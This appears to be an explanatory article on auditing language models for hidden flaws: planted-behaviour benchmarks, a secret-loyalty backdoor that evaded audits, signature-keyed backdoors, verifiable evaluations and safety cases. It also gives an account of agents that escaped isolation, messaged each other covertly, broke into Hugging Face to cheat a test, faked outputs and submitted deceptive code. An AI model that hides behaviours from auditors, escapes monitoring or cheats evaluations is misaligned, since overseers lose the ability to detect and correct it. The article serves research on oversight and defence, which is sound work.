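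One remedy is to make the tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool for simulating the environments in which people use a model. It is based on Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model audits another. Developers can also monitor real use, which avoids the need for realistic tests but reveals failures only once they are happening, and only if the monitors recognise them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make failures recognisable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

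### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can plant a flaw and see whether auditors find it, rather than calculate what an audit might miss, much as SoundnessBench does for verifiers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters its users, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

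The researchers trained models to show each behaviour in two ways, with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. The models often admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, again by two methods. Applying the four combinations of training to each of the 14 behaviours gave 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It wrote 25,000 tokens while questioning a model, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

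With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many different texts, which the audited model then continued without the usual chat format. Some tools made results worse. One that altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then claimed faults they didn't have and the agent followed false leads.

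The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits in the easiest group, where models had learned their behaviours from documents. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits in the hardest group, where models had learned their behaviours from demonstrations and had been trained more effectively not to confess. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

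Repeating an audit may also achieve less than one would expect, because the chance of success depends on the flaw. If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, ten audits would all fail only about 1% of the time. With ordinary chat, however, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. It rarely identified the special treatment of Anthropic researchers at all. A tool that made the model write the user's messages exposed this behaviour, because the imaginary users claimed to work for Anthropic. With that tool, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits of the models with the weaker training against confessing.

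### A loyalty that depends on the conversation

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a behaviour with a much narrower trigger. They trained three sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5 to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even by violence. The training data also included similar conversations in which the model refused, either about other politicians or without the trigger.

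In new conversations with the right politician and the trigger, each of the three models showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the trigger and at most 1% of those about another politician.

The researchers then audited the models with five techniques, such as asking about hidden loyalties directly or writing the first words of the model's answer for it. They used ten prompts per technique and ran each three times. They also varied how much the auditor knew:

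| What the auditor knew | Highest success rate of any technique on the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The trigger, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the trigger | 17% |

The first three rows cover 450 replies from each model, with no detections. If these had been independent tests, the upper limit on the detection rate would be 3/450, or 0.7%. The middle-sized model's rate was 69.5% in conversations with the trigger. The two figures are consistent because they describe different mixes of conversations.

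When the auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the behaviour appeared much more often, in 40 to 50% of the 20 automated Petri audits run on each model. But the smallest model's replies looked loyal in 70% of audits even before the loyalty training, so the replies alone didn't show that anyone had planted a loyalty, though comparing different politicians helped. An auditor could in principle test every plausible combination of politician and trigger, but Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive even for a moderately long list.

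Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the models. The researchers mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and had an AI monitor rate 100 random examples. When one conversation in eight was planted, the monitor gave its highest rating to seven examples, five of them planted. When one in 32 was planted, it gave that rating to three examples, one of them planted. A model trained on this more diluted data still showed the behaviour in 55.5% of the relevant conversations. However, outside auditors may not have access to the training data, and other research suggests that an attacker could disguise harmful examples from a monitor.

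### Flaws that nobody planted

It is tempting to use such success rates to interpret a real audit. Suppose that before the audit, we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. If the audit would find the flaw 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to

0.1 × 0.645 / (0.1 × 0.645 + 0.9) ≈ 6.7%.

If the audit's success rate is 58%, finding nothing would lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. With a success rate of 0%, as in the first three rows of the loyalty table, the probability would stay at 10%. The value of a clean audit therefore depends on the success rate, which nobody has measured for flaws that arise by accident.

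Accidental flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. AuditBench's agent knew that the model had a planted behaviour, had ten guesses and could not declare a model clean. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite earlier research in which narrow additional training left clear traces inside a model. A flaw that develops gradually during the main training may leave no such traces.

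Flaws may also be easier to find in practice than in the study. The researchers trained their models to hide the flaws, whereas an accidental flaw may appear openly in many conversations. Auditors can also use more capable models than the researchers did and spend far more than 25,000 tokens. But the audited models were fairly old too, and newer ones may be better at hiding a flaw.

The 14 behaviours in AuditBench aren't a random sample of possible flaws, so averaging over them doesn't give a detection rate for real models. The results are more useful for comparing tools, though a tool that helps with models trained one way may not help with models trained another way. They also refute the universal claim that an audit would surely find a serious flaw, because 450 replies failed to reveal a loyalty that appears in 70% of the relevant conversations.

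### Backdoors that tests can't find

Cryptography can be used to hide a flaw such as a backdoor, which is a behaviour that only a secret trigger activates. Feng and Stiller cite a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that backdoors in classifiers can be computationally undetectable under cryptographic assumptions.

One way to hide a backdoor in a model uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker builds this check into the model, which treats one part of its input as a message and another part as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. If nobody can forge a signature without the private key in a realistic amount of time, auditors who only run the model have no practical way to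 find an input that activates the backdoor, however many they try.

An auditor who can read the network's weights might still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor from people who have the weights and the training data, but only for networks trained by a particular method that uses random features. This requires a different assumption, that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. In 2024 another team showed how to build transformer backdoors that auditors can't activate without the trigger, again under cryptographic assumptions.

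The attacker can prove that the backdoor exists by revealing one signed input, which anyone can check quickly. Nobody else can produce such an input. These results rule out a general method that finds every backdoor by testing, unless the cryptography fails. They aren't evidence that any model in use has such a backdoor, and a flaw that arises by accident is unlikely to contain a signature scheme.

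A filter can sometimes block a flaw even if nobody has found its trigger. If the filter runs Feng and Stiller's judge on every reply and replaces any that leak with a fixed safe message, no prompt can make the combined system leak, whatever the model contains. This guarantee requires a trustworthy filter and covers only leaks the judge recognises. A password is easy to recognise in a reply, unlike deception or secret loyalty.

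## What can auditors hand over in place of a proof?

Auditors who find no flaw in a language model can't prove that it has none, but they can let other people check parts of their work. How useful this is depends on what those people can confirm, how much effort the checking takes, and what they must still accept without checking.

### A package that others can rerun

The simplest substitute for a proof is a package with everything needed to repeat the audit. It specifies the exact version of the model and contains the prompts, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks its words) and the logs. It also includes the grader, the program or set of instructions that decided which replies counted as failures. Liu and Gao (2026) published such a package with *Trusting the Tool*, a study of language models that look for security flaws in code. The package contains all the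 models' answers and the scripts that calculate every number in the paper.

Recalculating results from the logs takes almost no effort. Regrading a sample of replies takes some reading, but it can expose a grader that misses failures. Running the prompts again takes as much computing as the original test and may give different replies. Companies can change a model on their servers without notice, and answers can vary even when the settings remove all deliberate randomness.

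The recipient also has to trust that the logs are complete. If a model fails 3% of the time, a test with 100 independent prompts will find no failures about 5% of the time. A company that secretly runs the test 20 times has a 62% chance of at least one run with no failures, and it could publish a package with genuine logs from that run alone.

Announcing the test in advance makes this harder. The auditor can publish a hash of the plan, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Liu and Gao recorded hashes of their hypothesis and analysis script before they tested seven further models. But they published the hashes only after collecting the data, so readers have to trust that the hashes were recorded beforehand.

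If the model is secret, the recipient can't even confirm which model produced the logs. Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs both address this problem.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what runs inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this technology to run an auditor's secret questions on a company's secret model. Their protocol works as follows:

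1. The sealed environment starts from published software and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the public key and a hash of the software.
2. The company and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with the published software. The company then encrypts its model, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the test program, so that only the sealed environment can read them.
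3. The environment computes hashes of the model, the questions and the program, runs the test and outputs a single overall result.
4. A second attestation links these hashes to the result. The environment publishes it in a public log.
5. When someone later uses the model in another sealed environment, that environment confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the log, and it attests each reply.

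The recipient only has to check signatures and compare hashes, which is quick. Running the test took much more computation. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on 500 prompts from each of three safety benchmarks.

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| The same number of processor cores, unsealed | 2.04 | $2.61 |
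| Graphics processor (GPU), unsealed | 202 | $0.12 |

Running in the sealed environment cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU, mostly because the sealed environment used an ordinary processor. Sealing reduced the speed by only 10% but roughly doubled the cost, because it required renting a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version for GPUs with sealed environments could cost as little as five times the unsealed price.

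Memory limits also forced them to compress the model. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU. The hardware can attest that the compressed version came from the full one, but a test result for the compressed version may not hold for the full one.

The recipient still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, in this case Amazon, and to assume that nobody has breached the secure environment. Researchers have found several attacks on such environments. Running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would help recipients who trust only one of them, but a weakness in any one of these systems could then leak the model or the questions.

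### Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. It relies on cryptographic assumptions rather than on a manufacturer. The company first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a short fingerprint that prevents it from switching weights later. It then runs the model on a test question and records every intermediate value.

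Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a sum. The company proves that these sums are correct with random checks on polynomials, much like those in the interactive proofs for unsatisfiable formulas. For functions such as the exponential, it proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct pairs.

An interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the questions. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, the company derives each question from a hash of everything it has written so far. It can't predict the hash before it has settled on its answers, so the questions are practically as good as random ones.

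*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole evaluations. The company produces one proof for each test question, all tied to the same hash of the weights. It can then combine them into a further proof that reveals the overall score but not the individual answers. A user who later doubts that a reply came from the tested model can challenge the company to prove it.

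Producing the proofs is the main burden. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes and a 219-gigabyte key file to prove a single step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters. Newer systems can handle far larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured one of them, zkLLM, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the reported resource requirements of many others. One of these is *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves that committed weights reach a stated score on an auditor's texts.

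| System | Parameters | What the proof covers | Producing it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | one token | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | one run of the model | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | most of the calculation for a text of 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes | under half a second |

The machines and security settings differed, so the rows aren't directly comparable. At the speed in the last row, proving a score on 1,000 such texts would take one GPU about 36 hours. Proving times are still falling. *Sable* (2026) calculates that FlashProve, a recent system, needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM, although part of the difference comes from faster hardware.

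These proofs usually cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while the real model uses rounded decimals. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that the two versions' results can diverge on long texts, so an honest company may be unable to prove that its reply is genuine. Song instead records the real calculation and proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct within a small rounding tolerance.

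This takes less computation, but it can miss small deviations. If half of the pieces are wrong, the chance that 105 random ones are all correct is 2^(−105). A dishonest company could keep changing its data to get a more convenient selection, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts. The total chance of success is still about 2^(−41). However, with these default settings, a company may skip just under half of the calculation every time without breaking the rules. Lowering the limit to a tenth would require checking 691 pieces instead of 105.

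Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a stated model got a stated result on a stated test, but not that the test was any good. South and colleagues write that such evidence is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The auditors who collected 450 replies without noticing a planted loyalty could have proved that every reply was genuine, but the proof would not have revealed the loyalty.

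### Safety cases

Whether a test was adequate is a matter for argument, and a safety case sets out that argument so others can examine it. It starts with a main claim about a particular use of a system, breaks that claim into premises, and gives evidence for each. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft.

In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched one for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company. The main claim is that the agent won't smuggle out sensitive data. The evidence comes from an exercise in which a red team, a group that plays the attacker, builds models that try to steal data under conditions similar to those of real use. The company's monitoring and other safeguards try to stop them. The conclusion depends on three premises, and a critic can attack each one separately:

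| Premise | How a critic could attack it |
|---|---|
| The red team made its models as good at stealing data as the real agent could be | Show a method of theft that the red team missed |
| The safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the exercise | Find a way out that the exercise didn't include |
| The company was cautious when it estimated the risk in real use from the exercise | Show that a reasonable change in the assumptions raises the estimate |

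A critic of a safety case needs only one successful attack, which may be as easy to confirm as any other counterexample. Someone who accepts the case has to accept every premise and that the premises together are enough to support the conclusion. If each of three premises has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85%. With ten premises, it could be as low as 50%.

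Reading a safety case takes expert time, and programs can't check most of it. Its main advantage over an ordinary audit report is that readers can see which premises to question. But it can leave out a danger that nobody thought of, and then readers have no premise about that danger to question.

### How far to trust the auditors

Much of the evidence for a safety case is confidential, so outsiders depend on auditors who have seen it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

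| Level | How the auditors work | Is it feasible? | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They rely heavily on information from the company and mainly examine particular systems | Yes, this is the best current practice | The findings hold for these systems if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | They see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies | The findings also cover how the company handles risks, and depend less on its word |
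| AAL-3 | They take still fewer assumptions for granted and cover more systems and procedures | Not yet | Little depends on the company's word, but serious deception is still possible |
| AAL-4 | They test the company's claims thoroughly enough to detect any serious deception | Not yet | The company did not deceive the auditors about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change, because a new version of a model can make a report outdated within days.

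A high level doesn't mean a model is safe. Even at AAL-4, a model could have a flaw that neither the company nor the auditors know about.

### What auditors gain from more access

Companies are often reluctant to give auditors access to a model's internals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much this access helps and whether more data or computing power can replace it. In the experiments, the auditor was a small neural network trained for the task. The researchers varied its size, how much of the audited model it could see, and how many queries or replies it had.

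In the first task, the auditor had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor was fairly large, and a larger auditor reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the difference depends only on the classifier's outputs.

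In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. An auditor who saw only the predictions did no better than chance, regardless of its size or the amount of data. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction improved the auditor's performance by 0.08 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the classifier's last hidden layer added another 0.06, and its first hidden layer 0.05.

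Another way to deal with this kind of cheating is an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof that links each response to its input. The auditor could then detect a switch without seeing the model's internals.

The third task was to recognise lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Without access to hidden layers, an auditor trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 after 100 transcripts and 0.98 after 3,000. Access to further layers added little.

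These figures are for the kind of lie the auditor had learned from, in which the model was instructed to deceive. With full access and all the data, the auditor averaged 0.99 on these lies but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one of the other kinds, in which models deliberately chose a wrong answer to a potentially harmful question, it did no better than guessing for two of the models. More training data often made its results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse.

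The amount of data that extra access can replace therefore depends on the task, and a high score on known lies is weak evidence of how well a method will do on unknown ones. The results are also a lower limit on what auditors can achieve, since a better method might do more with the same resources. In an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered an objective that researchers had hidden in the model, while a team that could only send it prompts did not.

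### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit known security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through the storage of a tool for installing software. Around 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for information that would help them cheat in the test. A safety case that assumed the agents couldn't communicate would have been wrong.

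Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their work:

- They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the way the behaviour had arisen in training were out of scope.
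- They couldn't send prompts to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had more than 100. The public report paraphrases some of the others.

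The investigators took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals noted in the report. They stand by those conclusions, but acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

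More access improved the report. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, it provided 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether the data was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Even if they had traced all 100, the 3/N rule would still allow for other agents having written up to about 3%.

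The logs were not entirely reliable. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 96 transcripts contained false outputs that agents had created on purpose. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. They saw no agent succeed in altering the original logs, but METR can't rule out that one did.

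Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These reading agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description.

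Readers of the public report can check very little of this. They don't have the transcripts, so they can't count the agents again, read quotations in context or judge whether a paraphrase is accurate. They have to trust the investigators, who had to trust OpenAI's selection of data and the AI agents' reading of it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR's team didn't see that report before publication or check its claims.

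The break-in is not in doubt, since its victim was an outside company. Readers depend much more on the investigators for claims that the agents did not do something, such as alter the original logs.

### False assurances and false alarms

When AI models do part of an auditor's work, it matters how they treat other people's claims. Liu and Gao tested this by asking models to decide whether functions written in C or C++ were safe. The functions came in pairs, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The models also received notes that supposedly came from an analysis program.

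Some of the notes were false assurances that the flawed version contained a check it didn't have, such as testing a number before using it. Others were false alarms that the repaired version lacked a check it did have. The researchers compared both with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of having notes at all.

The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances. False alarms, however, raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly called safe from 67% to 79%. The alarm made the model look for the supposedly missing check, which it usually found.

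Models that call almost everything unsafe make such comparisons difficult, because a false alarm can hardly push them further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the answers towards its own claim:

- assurance shift = P("safe" with a false assurance) − P("safe" with true notes)
- alarm shift = P("unsafe" with a false alarm) − P("unsafe" with true notes)

They then used seven models they hadn't tested before to check the hypothesis that the assurance shift would be larger than the alarm shift. The assurance shift averaged 0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06. The mean difference was 0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), and six of the seven models showed the expected pattern. False assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws that four of these models found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any model in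 the study.

During the audits, deepseek-chat disputed false assurances in only 28% of its answers, compared with 80% for false alarms. One possible reason is that false assurances are harder to refute. An auditor can refute a false alarm by pointing to the check, but refuting a false assurance may require confirming that no such check exists anywhere on the way to the operation. However, when the researchers asked the model to examine each note in a separate step, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This suggests that it could recognise most false assurances but usually didn't check them during the audits.

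Changing the instructions didn't reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised the share of flaws found from 64% to 82% in one set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% in another, where the gain could have been due to chance. A separate checking step that told the model which notes the code contradicted worked better, raising the share from 54% to 66% in a new set. A second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

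The researchers invented the false notes themselves and showed the models single functions rather than whole programs, so the effect may be larger or smaller in practice. Still, an AI reviewer that behaves like most of these models may accept a summary saying that earlier auditors found nothing wrong, and look less carefully as a result.

### The best evidence for five claims

The table combines these forms of evidence with the proofs and tests from earlier sections.

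| Claim | Best available evidence | What the recipient can check | What the recipient must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure occurred | The complete input and environment, or a full transcript | Run the input again, or read the transcript | That the transcript is genuine and that the behaviour really counts as a failure |
| The failure rate is below a limit | Many clean tests with a limit of 3/N, supported by an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof | The signatures or the proof, and the calculation of the limit | That the tests resemble real use, the grader recognises failures and the company reported every run |
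| No input in a region fails | A proof tree from a neural network verifier, so far only for small networks | Run a proof checker, preferably one with exact arithmetic | The checker, the description of the region and of failure, and the match between exact arithmetic and the real computer |
| A circuit explains a behaviour | A compact proof for tiny networks, or a verifier's result that a circuit matches a small network throughout a region | Repeat the calculation or run the verifier again | The verifier, the choice of values for the rest of the network, and that the matching circuit is the mechanism the network uses |
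| The model has no hidden objective | No certificate exists. The best evidence is a clean audit with access to the weights and training data, using methods that have found planted objectives | Read the report and, with the same access, repeat the audit | The auditors, the company's data, and that a real hidden objective would be as easy to find as a planted one |
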